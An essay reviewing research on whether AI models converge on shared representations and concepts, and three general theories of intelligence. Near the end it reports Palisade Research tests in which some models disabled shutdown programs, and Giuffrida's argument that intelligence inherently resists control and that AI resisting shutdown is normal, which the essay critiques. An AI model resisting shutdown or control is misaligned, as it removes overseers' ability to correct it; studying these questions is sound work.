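Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, distant as well as close. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. The two kinds of measure can give very different results, as in this example of two tiny models that encode each item as a single number.

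| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Truck | 11 | 21 |
| Cup | 20 | 10 |
| Bowl | 21 | 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap is 1. But Model A puts the dishes farthest from the animals, while Model B puts the vehicles farthest from them. With one number per item, the standard version of CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. Here, CKA is only 0.25.

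### Why better models might agree

Huh and colleagues used neighbor overlap to compare 78 image models. The models that did well on many visual tasks were similar to one another, while the weak ones varied more. Better language models were also more similar to image models, but the highest overlap between the two was only 0.16. With ten neighbors per item and about a thousand items, random pairing would give an overlap of about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so some of the gap probably comes from what short captions leave out.

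They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, so two large networks are less likely to solve the same problem in different, needlessly complicated ways.

Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how images and text could lead to the same representation. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two things occurred close together. In an idealized world, such a network makes the similarity of two items, up to a constant, equal to

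log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose forks appear in 100 of 1,000 scenes, knives in 100, and both in 50. Their similarity is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If every scene has both a photo and a complete description, an image model and a language model will have the same counts and therefore the same similarity.

The proof assumes that photos and descriptions both preserve everything about a scene. Real photos and descriptions leave things out, and it is hard to see how a photo could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only among systems that have to do many tasks, so a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane might have little in common.

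### How much of the likeness is chance?

Larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons. CKA tends to give unrelated encodings a higher score when the encodings are longer lists of numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

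Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that each photo went with a random caption, and recomputing the best match many times. They set a threshold that chance would exceed only about 5 percent of the time, then calculated

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with any negative result counted as zero. The made-up numbers below show how this can change a trend.

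| Pair of models | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Larger | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

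To explain this pattern, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that networks encode an object as a combination of attributes, such as "furry" and "has four legs". Two models might detect the same attributes but weight them differently. Objects that share many attributes would still be neighbors in both models, but the overall layout could differ. As evidence, they found that attributes extracted from image and language models often matched better than the original encodings did. Language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison) also agreed more about common words than rare ones, probably because they had seen more examples of the common ones.

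### Alike before training, different after it

Networks can also be alike because of their design. In May 2026, Usama and Chang reported in *Convergence Without Understanding* that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with average CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Neighbor overlap was also higher among the untrained models. An untrained network knows nothing about the world, so this similarity must come from the models' shared design and the text they are given.

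This seriously weakens a high similarity score between two language models as evidence of convergence. It is less likely to explain the overlap between photos and captions, because an untrained network has not learned to associate the word "dog" with a picture of one.

Usama and Chang also compared the models as they worked on 800 reasoning problems. They split each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The claim about reasoning is less certain, because the later layers also prepare the model's output, and models can word the same answer differently.

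The models were generally more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas questions about science or everyday life allow more approaches. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

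### Learning to predict what happens next

A shared task can make networks more alike even when they receive different inputs. Li, Ma and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using programs that predict how an environment will change when an agent acts, known as world models. The five simulated tasks included navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each world model used one of several existing image models to encode images, and a predictor with the same basic design to predict what would happen next.

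During training, predictors that used two different image models, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to a reference predictor on most tasks. Similarity between the image models doesn't fully explain this, because the predictors were usually less alike than the image models at first and became more alike as they trained. But a predictor that used ResNet, an image model with a different architecture, showed no clear convergence, and longer training didn't make the others steadily more alike.

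Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with a small trained adapter in between. One combination solved the maze 90 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for each original predictor. On a harder navigation task, the same combination succeeded 62 percent of the time, and two other combinations almost always failed. So the predictors had learned partly interchangeable ways of representing the same environment, at least when their designs were similar.

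### Did the correction go too far?

In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that agreement extends beyond neighborhoods. For each model, the researchers connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links. Better models shared more links, even after calibration, but agreed much less about the lengths of the links.

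In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that this is mostly neighbor overlap in another form. A shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbor, and such links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared.

Their main criticism is that a few layers with unusually high chance scores can raise the calibration threshold for the whole model. The threshold comes from the best chance match between any two layers, but those may not be the layers with the best real match. Within one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall layouts of different models are converging.

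Neighbor overlap also depends on the size of the collection tested. *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), which Shi and colleagues discuss, found that the overlap between image and language models collapses on much larger collections unless the number of neighbors grows too. Among a thousand photos, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent, and for a photo of a dog they might be any other dogs. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001 percent and might all show the same breed in the same pose, which is more detail than most captions give. Models may therefore agree on broad categories but disagree on fine distinctions.

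A November experiment gives the hypothesis new support by testing how encodings affect a model's answers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated which change inside a network would most increase its tendency to produce each word. They then used about 1,400 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to find a rotation that lined up these changes in a text-only language model with those in a model that answers questions about images. When they rotated the language model's difference between "elephant" and "dog" and added it to the image model's encoding of a dog photo, the image model answered that the photo showed an elephant.

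Similar rotations worked for image classifiers that had never seen text. So some of the structure that different networks share affects their output, which is hard to explain as an accident of measurement. Among language models, this similarity grew with size up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and then leveled off.

### The same world or the same source?

Even when models really are alike, the cause may be their training data. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who noticed that, with enough training, almost all sufficiently large models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point. Image and language models learn from different files, but people took the photos, chose their subjects and wrote the captions. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments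 and theories", not on reality as such.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds that similarity between two models doesn't show what either one represents. Two networks might both group photos of cows together because of the cows, or because of the grass they usually stand on. To find out, researchers would have to study how each network uses its encoding of the photos, for example by showing it cows on a beach.

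### Natural and convergent concepts

The dispute about networks is part of a larger one about concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world allows compact summaries that are useful in many situations, and that many kinds of mind will discover them. The standard example is temperature, which meets the condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about recovering one agent's concepts from another's.

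*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, defends the weaker claim that learners tend to arrive at the same concepts when they have similar surroundings, tasks, and limits on memory and computing power. Describing every atom in an apple would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but a few numbers, such as the apple's position and speed, are often enough to predict where it will go. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to treat the apple as one object. On this view, visiting aliens would probably understand arithmetic and solid objects, but would share concepts like money and promises mainly if they had studied humans.

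The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares them to the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight, which are two aspects of the same phenomenon. But their predictions differ when the learners change. A concept that is a feature of the world should still be learned under a new architecture or a new kind of training, while one that depends on similar learners may not be.

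Image classifiers are evidence for the weaker claim. A standard classifier recognizes an apple in ordinary photos as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make it classify the apple as a toaster. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, a photo of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline and used the cloud's white as snow. Human-like visual concepts therefore seem to depend partly on how the network processes images.

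### From shared concepts to shared goals

If all advanced AI systems came to share the human concept of "good", it would be easier to give them good goals. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world already contained an accurate representation of human values, designers could build a fairly simple mechanism that pointed to it as the target, instead of writing out everything that people care about. It also says this is far from a complete safety plan.

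If a system has roughly a million concepts, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any one of them, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This might save a lot of work, since a full description of human values would take far more information. But 20 answers would pick out "profit" or "paperclip" just as easily, and the system's understanding of "good" doesn't supply the answers that pick out "good".

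The argument from moral truths has the same gap, because an intelligence could know what is good without caring about it. Another commenter on the May essay similarly argues that instincts determine what people are motivated to do, while concepts determine how they categorize the world. People understand what it would mean to be completely selfish or completely selfless without being either. Learning what people mean by "good" helps a language model predict what they will write, but it could learn this whatever its own goals were.

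The dog and elephant experiment illustrates the same point inside a network. Murphy and Brostow changed what a model reported by adding a difference between two concepts. Someone who found a similar difference between "honest" and "dishonest" could add or subtract it. A shared representation would make both changes easier to transfer from one model to another.

Shared concepts could still influence goals somewhat. A system can only aim at things it can represent, so systems with the same concepts can aim at the same things. If training tends to attach goals to concepts that are already simple and well developed, it might favor the same few goals in many systems. Similarity scores don't test whether training does this. The surveys of language models' preferences are more direct evidence, although the preferences they find often have little effect on what the models do.

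Two systems that both aim at "good" might still end up with different goals if their concepts of it differ slightly. Suppose one system's concept agrees with ours on 999 plans out of 1,000 but scores the remaining one much too high. If the system picked at random from the plans it judged acceptable, it would rarely go wrong. But if it searched 10,000 plans for the highest score, it would find about ten overrated ones and probably choose one of them. A second system with different errors would choose a different plan.

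This is the main reason the May essay's author worries about handing important decisions to AI. The author thinks that Claude Opus 3 may be genuinely good, but that its concept of goodness might match the human one only in ordinary cases, as an image classifier's concept of an apple does. Strong optimization could then make the two concepts diverge. The author doesn't know whether "good" is a natural concept or only a convergent one. A commenter who defends natural abstractions guesses that it isn't natural. Another suggests that it reflects humans' evolution as social primates, so intelligent creatures with a more ant-like society might not share it.

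## Three proposed general theories of intelligence

Most of the evidence about convergence concerns one kind of intelligence at a time, such as that of crows, octopuses or language models. A general theory would apply to all of them and to minds that nobody has met or built. Computer scientists have proposed a mathematical measure that covers any agent, an evolutionary biologist has proposed an account based on ecology, and a journalist has argued that thinking itself requires certain goals.

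### A score for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) measure an agent's ability to achieve goals by having it take turns with an environment. Each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a task to every kind of agent. A trainer can't tell a dog in words to roll over, but can give it a treat when it does.

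The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights reward it for doing so. The score is

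Υ = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the total reward the agent collects on average in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The table gives made-up numbers for three environments and two agents. (Real games need much longer programs.)

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
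|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Escaping from a maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.2 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.2/256, or about 0.120. The chess program scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1/256, or about 0.020. The generalist plays chess badly but scores about six times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had very low universal intelligence.

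They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses, so a person might do poorly in complex environments that look nothing like ours, and might not score much higher than some learning programs.

The measure also ignores how much memory and computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could think as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Leaving out limits on memory and computing power is reasonable for a definition, but those limits are one of the main reasons to expect different minds to form the same concepts.

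### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As it gains experience, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then picks the action with the highest average future reward.

Suppose only two hypotheses are left, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and that both have predicted everything so far equally well. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Turning left would earn 0.5 if the simpler hypothesis is true and 1 if the other is. Turning right would earn 0.7 if the simpler hypothesis is true and nothing if the other is. The probability-weighted averages are 0.6 for left and 0.56 for right, so AIXI turns left.

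Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. To show that a program is the shortest one that does a job, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Even if we knew every complexity, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

Two copies of AIXI with the same experiences would choose the same actions, apart from ties. But AIXI's rewards come from its environment, so one environment could reward making paperclips and another destroying them. Legg and Hutter accept that the agent's goal is fixed in the sense that it always seeks reward, but they put no limits on what earns it. AIXI agents therefore share a final goal only in that limited sense.

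The same feature causes trouble when we compare real minds. A version of AIXI that minimizes reward must be just as skillful as the original, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r makes it a perfect maximizer, yet it gets the lowest possible score. An able agent that cares about something other than the reward can therefore look stupid. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem in animal research, where a test of whether an animal can solve a task also tests whether it has worked out what the task is.

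Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, call universal AI the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence and base their forecasts on it. They consider four routes to superintelligence: scaling up human-level AI, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. None of these routes implies a particular final goal, so universal AI remains a theory of ability.

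### When the reference machine changes

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a fixed "reference machine", which plays the role of the programming language. Suppose we switch to a machine with chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits and the coin game takes 8. The generalist's score falls to about 0.047 and the chess program's rises to about 0.129, which reverses their ranking.

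Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the choice of machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without a restriction on the machine, the difference can be almost as large as possible. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it gets nearly the highest score. An AIXI built on one machine can get nearly the lowest score on another.

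The choice of machine also affects what AIXI does. Suppose its machine makes it 90 percent sure that departing from a routine will lead to zero reward forever. The routine earns 0.3, while departing from it has an expected reward of at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so AIXI sticks to the routine. It never discovers its mistake, because the false hypothesis and the true one make the same predictions while it follows the routine. Leike and Hutter give the example of an AIXI that must predict a sequence of ones and zeros and gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half.

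An agent that predicts but never acts doesn't have this problem. One machine can run a translation program for another, so changing the machine changes the limit on the predictor's total errors by only a fixed amount. Two ideal observers who watch the same film will end up expecting much the same things, even if they started with different assumptions, but ideal agents who choose where to look may not, because one may never look where the other does. This is a good reason to expect models of the world to converge more easily than behavior, particularly among systems that learn from fixed collections of text or photos.

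More exploration would help, and Leike and Hutter cite an agent that explores enough to approach the best possible average reward on any machine. But the agent must try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It could also meet this standard by entering a trap, where its actions make little difference and even the best policy earns very little.

Nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. This makes it hard to dismiss these machines as contrived, even though somebody has to build the false belief into them and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. That is a serious limitation for a theory meant to cover every possible mind.

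### Intelligence as reducing uncertainty

The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg wants a theory that also explains where intelligence comes from. His *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024) defines intelligence as resolving uncertainty to produce a result or goal, and applies this definition to everything from crystals to people. It divides intelligence into two abilities, solving and planning. Solving means reducing uncertainty at a single step, such as finding a good move in chess. Planning means choosing a sequence of steps that leads efficiently to the goal.

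Hochberg measures both in units of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In his simpler equations,

solving = average over the steps of (relevance to the goal × information gained / information available)

planning = average information per step on the chosen path / average information per step on the best path

intelligence = solving × (α + β × planning), where α + β = 1

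Suppose a doctor orders two relevant tests to diagnose a patient. The first could provide 4 bits of information, and the doctor gets 3 from the results. The second could provide 2 bits, and the doctor gets 1. The solving score is (3/4 + 1/2)/2, or 0.625. The two tests could provide 3 bits each on average, compared with 4 for the best possible tests, so the planning score is 3/4, or 0.75. If α and β are both 1/2, the doctor's intelligence on this task is 0.625 × 0.875, or about 0.55.

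Hochberg acknowledges that any choice of the weights α and β is arbitrary. He compares a student who uses a smart method but gets the wrong answer with one who gets the right answer by a dumb method. The second student would score higher on a multiple-choice exam, but an examiner who cares about the reasoning would favor the first.

### Difficulty, surprise and outside help

Hochberg defines a goal's difficulty relative to the agent pursuing it. He divides the goal's complexity (the least information needed to achieve it) by the agent's expected ability at goals of that kind. A 12-bit diagnosis has a difficulty of 3 for a student with an ability of 4, and 0.5 for a specialist with an ability of 24. An agent's ability falls as goals become less like those it has met before, and Hochberg calls this unfamiliarity surprisal.

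He then defines achievement as difficulty × intelligence / ability. If the student and the specialist both have an intelligence of 0.5 on this case, the student's achievement is 3 × 0.5/4, or 0.375, and the specialist's is about 0.01. The student scores 36 times as high for the same performance. This is a sensible measure of how far someone exceeded expectations, but a poor way to compare the abilities of a crow and a chatbot. Hochberg also offers a version that uses a population's average ability instead, so the student and the specialist get the same score.

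Much of what an agent achieves depends on outside support, such as tools, companions and institutions, which Hochberg calls proxies. In his equation, a proxy makes the goal less difficult and improves the agent's performance. Suppose a reference book reduces the difficulty of the student's case from 3 to 2. If the student's intelligence score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, achievement rises to 0.4. If it rises only to 0.6, achievement falls to 0.3, because the higher score doesn't make up for the lower difficulty. Similarly, we give someone less credit for a sum they did on a calculator.

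Proxies can also take over planning. Hochberg cites a study by Duncan and colleagues, who found that people of different abilities did equally well on complex problems once an examiner had split the problems into parts. He thinks human culture works as a proxy for the whole group and may account for much of the difference between human intelligence and that of other primates.

### Niches and divergence

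Each system has what Hochberg calls an intelligence niche, made up of the environments, abilities and goals that are relevant to it. He connects niches to evolution with a simple expression:

change in a trait's average ∝ p × (achievement of those with the changed trait / average achievement)

Here p is the share of the population's fitness that depends on a given task. Suppose finding hidden food accounts for 40 percent of fitness in one bird species and 5 percent in another, and that a change in spatial memory makes birds with it 1.2 times as good at this task as the average bird. The expression gives 0.48 for the first species and 0.06 for the second, so the trait should change eight times as fast in the first. This fits the finding that corvids that store food have better spatial memory than those that don't.

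The expression is only a sketch. Taken literally, it predicts that a trait will increase even if those that have it do worse than average, as long as the scores are positive. Counting only the advantage over the average, which is 0.2 in this example, would fix this.

The theory suggests that intelligent systems in niches with similar demands will develop similar abilities, whatever their origin. It gives less reason to expect shared goals. Organisms all have to survive, grow and reproduce, but Hochberg notes that even two members of the same species can eat similar food and differ in, for example, whether they play a musical instrument. He also expects intelligent systems to keep entering new niches, and suggests that failed attempts and dead ends may supply material for play, games and art. If so, more intelligence should increase the variety of goals. AI systems might be an exception while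 they share the niche of being useful to people.

The equations don't predict which goals a system will have, because the goal is an input, as the reward is in AIXI. Hochberg's definition even covers crystals, because atoms become more orderly as a crystal forms. He states explicitly that crystals don't set goals, so much of what he calls intelligence involves no final goal.

### Hochberg's predictions

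Hochberg predicts that solving evolved before planning, and that it also comes first as an individual develops or when it enters a new niche. He expects success at simple goals to depend mostly on solving, and success at complex ones to depend more on planning. He also expects difficulty and surprisal to keep falling in a familiar niche and to rise as a system moves into a new one. When a new tool such as the internet appears, he expects a few people to benefit greatly at first and most people later. Relying on tools could also weaken the abilities they replace.

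He calls these predictions testable but admits that the framework is not yet readily testable. He also says that an agent's expected ability, which several of the equations depend on, may be impossible to estimate.

One part of the theory, Hochberg's list of which systems have which abilities, already looks out of date. Hochberg credits planning to humans and, less certainly, to vertebrates, cephalopods and some social species, but not to AI. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which seems hard to do without dividing the work into subgoals. This doesn't refute the equations, because the list doesn't follow from them.

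### Goals that thinking might require

The journalist Andréa Morris Giuffrida makes a much bolder claim about the means that agents with different final goals tend to share. Giuffrida argues that three of these (autonomy, persistence and gaining knowledge) are preconditions of any intelligence, while seeking power arises only under certain pressures. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (Morris, 2025), and then in a master's thesis with the same title (Giuffrida, 2026).

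This is modeled on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of how life began. One kind of molecule might speed up the production of a second, the second might speed up a third, and the third might speed up the first. None of them could keep going alone, but together they form a self-sustaining network. Giuffrida thinks autonomy, persistence and knowledge support each other in the same way. A system has to last long enough to learn, it needs knowledge to choose its own actions, and it has to choose its own actions to keep itself going. Giuffrida argues that the system would collapse if any one of the three were missing.

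Giuffrida calls this claim "axiomatic", meaning it follows from what intelligence is. He defines cognition as adaptive information processing and argues that nothing can adapt without autonomy, continued existence and new knowledge. A table of supporting examples in the preprint lists cells, plants, octopuses, the economy and AI as having sensing, memory and goal-setting, and tentatively includes plasmoids, glowing atmospheric phenomena such as ball lightning.

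If Giuffrida is right, every intelligent system will resist control to some degree, and an AI that resists shutdown is behaving normally. Competition for power may not be universal, since people have to eat other organisms to live but plants make their own food. AI doesn't need to eat other organisms, but it learns from human writing and depends on power grids and hardware that people control. Giuffrida suggests that an AI with its own energy supply might find cooperation more stable than conflict, and therefore recommends that people prepare to negotiate with advanced AI instead of trying to control it.

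### Needing something and wanting it

The main difficulty is that a system can need something in order to think without having it as a goal. People need a liver to think, but for most of history they made plans without knowing what a liver did. A chess program has to keep running to find a move, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from closing it.

The need to exist while thinking doesn't imply a goal of existing for as long as possible. To add two numbers, a system only has to exist until it has the answer. Octopuses are intelligent, though most breed once and then die.

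The argument about autonomy uses the word in two senses. Giuffrida says that a system is autonomous if it generates and pursues its own subgoals, and says this is different from being free of outside control. But the conclusion that intelligent systems resist control is about autonomy in the second sense. A car's navigation system that finds a way around a closed road has generated new subgoals, and the driver can still switch it off.

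Giuffrida could reply that a system with no goals of its own is a tool and not truly intelligent. That would make the claim true by definition, but the claim would no longer cover some systems whose behavior we need to predict. For example, a superintelligent oracle that only answered questions might count as a tool.

### The evidence from shutdown tests

Giuffrida also cites experiments, including tests in which Palisade Research gave AI models a task and then tried to shut them down. Some models disabled the shutdown program, and often said they did it to finish the task. When the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", OpenAI's o3 resisted less, though the other models didn't. A warning that the model was the only copy and would never run again after a shutdown substantially increased resistance in every model tested.

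These results show that some models act to keep themselves running, but not that all intelligence must do so. Resistance that depends so much on wording could come from the task, the training or the human stories that models learn from. Giuffrida attributes competitive behavior in AI to human data and incentives, which could explain self-preservation just as well. To show that self-preservation is universal and competitive behavior isn't, we would need systems that never learned from people.

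Giuffrida asks whether there is a meaningful difference between wanting to achieve one's goals and wanting to survive. There is, and researchers could test for it by offering to replace a model with one that is certain to finish its task. A model that pursues survival only to finish the task should accept, so a refusal would suggest that it pursues survival for its own sake.

### Would self-sufficiency prevent conflict?

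The claim that power-seeking depends on circumstances is more plausible. Tarsney's results on power also suggest that an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength might gain little from seeking more power. But Giuffrida's explanation in terms of food is too narrow. Trees don't eat each other, but a tree that grows taller than its neighbor takes the neighbor's light. Similarly, two AI systems that run on solar power could compete for the same land.

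Giuffrida acknowledges that plants compete but says they do so less aggressively. Giuffrida also points out that organisms that make their own food account for about 80 percent of the living mass on Earth. That figure mostly reflects the weight of plants, so it doesn't show that most minds are peaceful.

The two halves of the proposal are also in tension. If every intelligence tries to protect its existence and autonomy, then power will be useful to it whenever something threatens them. Giuffrida accepts that a self-sufficient AI would defend itself, and that an AI devoted to stability might protect the planet's ecosystem at the expense of individual people. Giuffrida hopes that AI would value people as a source of knowledge about experience that it couldn't copy, but it might need only a few people for that.

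### What would count against each theory

The Legg-Hutter measure is a definition, so no observation could refute it, but claims about it can be wrong. A 2015 proof by Leike and Hutter ended the hope that AIXI was the best agent in some absolute sense. Researchers could test Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple machines by generating random environments in two simple programming languages and ranking the same agents in both. If the rankings of very capable agents often differed, the expectation would be wrong.

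Hochberg's theory makes claims about nature, so evidence should be able to count against it more directly. Researchers could measure solving and planning separately, then give the same people or animals a series of increasingly complex puzzles. If solving still predicted success on the hardest puzzles better than planning did, that would contradict one of his main predictions. But he says planning becomes useful when a goal is complex relative to an agent's abilities. Without an independent measure of those abilities, a defender could always say the puzzles weren't complex enough.

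Giuffrida's theory is easier to test if we decide in advance what counts as intelligent. A system that learned, set its own goals and did not resist shutdown would be strong evidence against the theory. If Giuffrida reclassified every such system as a tool, the theory could not be disproved.

Researchers could test the part about power with a different experiment, training agents without any human data in a simulated world where each has plenty of energy and nothing to compete for. If the agents still tried to dominate one another, that would be evidence against Giuffrida's explanation of power-seeking. If they didn't, the result would fit both Giuffrida's theory and the ordinary view that agents seek power only when it is useful. To help distinguish between the two, researchers could shut the agents down after they had finished all their tasks. On the ordinary view, the agents would have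 no reason left to resist, but if every intelligence has persistence as a goal, they should resist anyway.

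## Is a general theory of intelligence needed?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence about convergence comes from animals, people and present AI systems. It may not apply to very different minds. Some researchers think only a general theory could show which findings will apply. Others doubt that such a theory exists or is needed.

### Alien scientists

The argument for a theory is that a pattern is a poor guide to new cases unless we know its cause. Someone who had studied only sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs might conclude that fast-moving things are streamlined. That would hold for submarines but not for spacecraft, which are much faster but have almost nothing to push through. We know where the pattern stops because we know that the shape reduces drag. We don't have comparable knowledge about minds, so if crows and language models turned out to share some motive,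 we couldn't tell whether a superintelligence would share it too.

The AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar suggest a way to look for such causes. They imagine scientists from another universe who have digital models of Earth's animals and part of their family tree, but know nothing about our physics. The scientists notice that unrelated lineages keep evolving the same body shape. From many cases like this, they could probably work out a fair amount about water and how things move through it. Kulveit and Hadshar think AI researchers are in a similar position because they don't know the "physics" of intelligence. Features that evolved repeatedly might reveal selection pressures that also act on AI.

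This assumes that AI systems are under the same pressures. Kulveit and Hadshar compare convergence to a basin, where things that start on different slopes end up at the same low point. Only lineages that start inside the basin converge, and fast swimmers without a backbone apparently started outside it. AI may start outside many of the basins that matter for animals. An animal that never looks for food starves, but a language model gets electricity without looking for it, so the pressure that produced hunger doesn't act on it. Limited memory, however, affects both. Kulveit and Hadshar admit that it can be very hard to work out what a case of convergence depends on.

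Examples from outside biology would help with this. A reader of their essay points out that hormones have similar effects in many parts of the body, and that computer programs exchange messages in fixed formats. If bodies and software both develop standard signals, the cause can't be unique to living cells. But standard signals are a means, and organizations with very different goals, such as a hospital and a drug cartel, both need them.

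### One thing or many?

A general theory is possible only if intelligent systems have something important in common. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that researchers disagree about whether they do, often without noticing. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank systems. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a body and its surroundings, with no common scale for comparing them.

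Desert ants are one of the disputed cases. An ant that wanders 30 meters north and 40 meters east can walk the 50 meters straight home because it keeps track of distances and directions. This method works well on open ground, but landmarks work better in a forest full of obstacles. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists answer that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the description "path planning", and that the ant and an animal in the forest face different problems.

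It seems more useful to ask whether the shared description predicts anything. If it let us predict, from the layout of a third species' habitat, how that species navigates, the realists would have a point, whatever the ant's problem "really" is.

The two sides also interpret the same AI results differently. When larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern matching on tests that people chose. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who quotes an engineer's joke comparing claims of early progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. When a model fails, realists expect more training or a better design to fix the problem, while pluralists suspect that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind.

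AI systems' failures are weak evidence for pluralism if later systems keep overcoming them. The paper cites, for example, GPT-4's trouble with long-term planning, but the systems that translated the 500,000-line program seem to have less trouble with it. A pluralist can still reply that programming is only one kind of task, but that reply becomes less convincing as AI systems succeed at more kinds of tasks.

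Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing. They suggest that pluralists would do better to compare systems by other properties, such as how dangerous they are to other agents.

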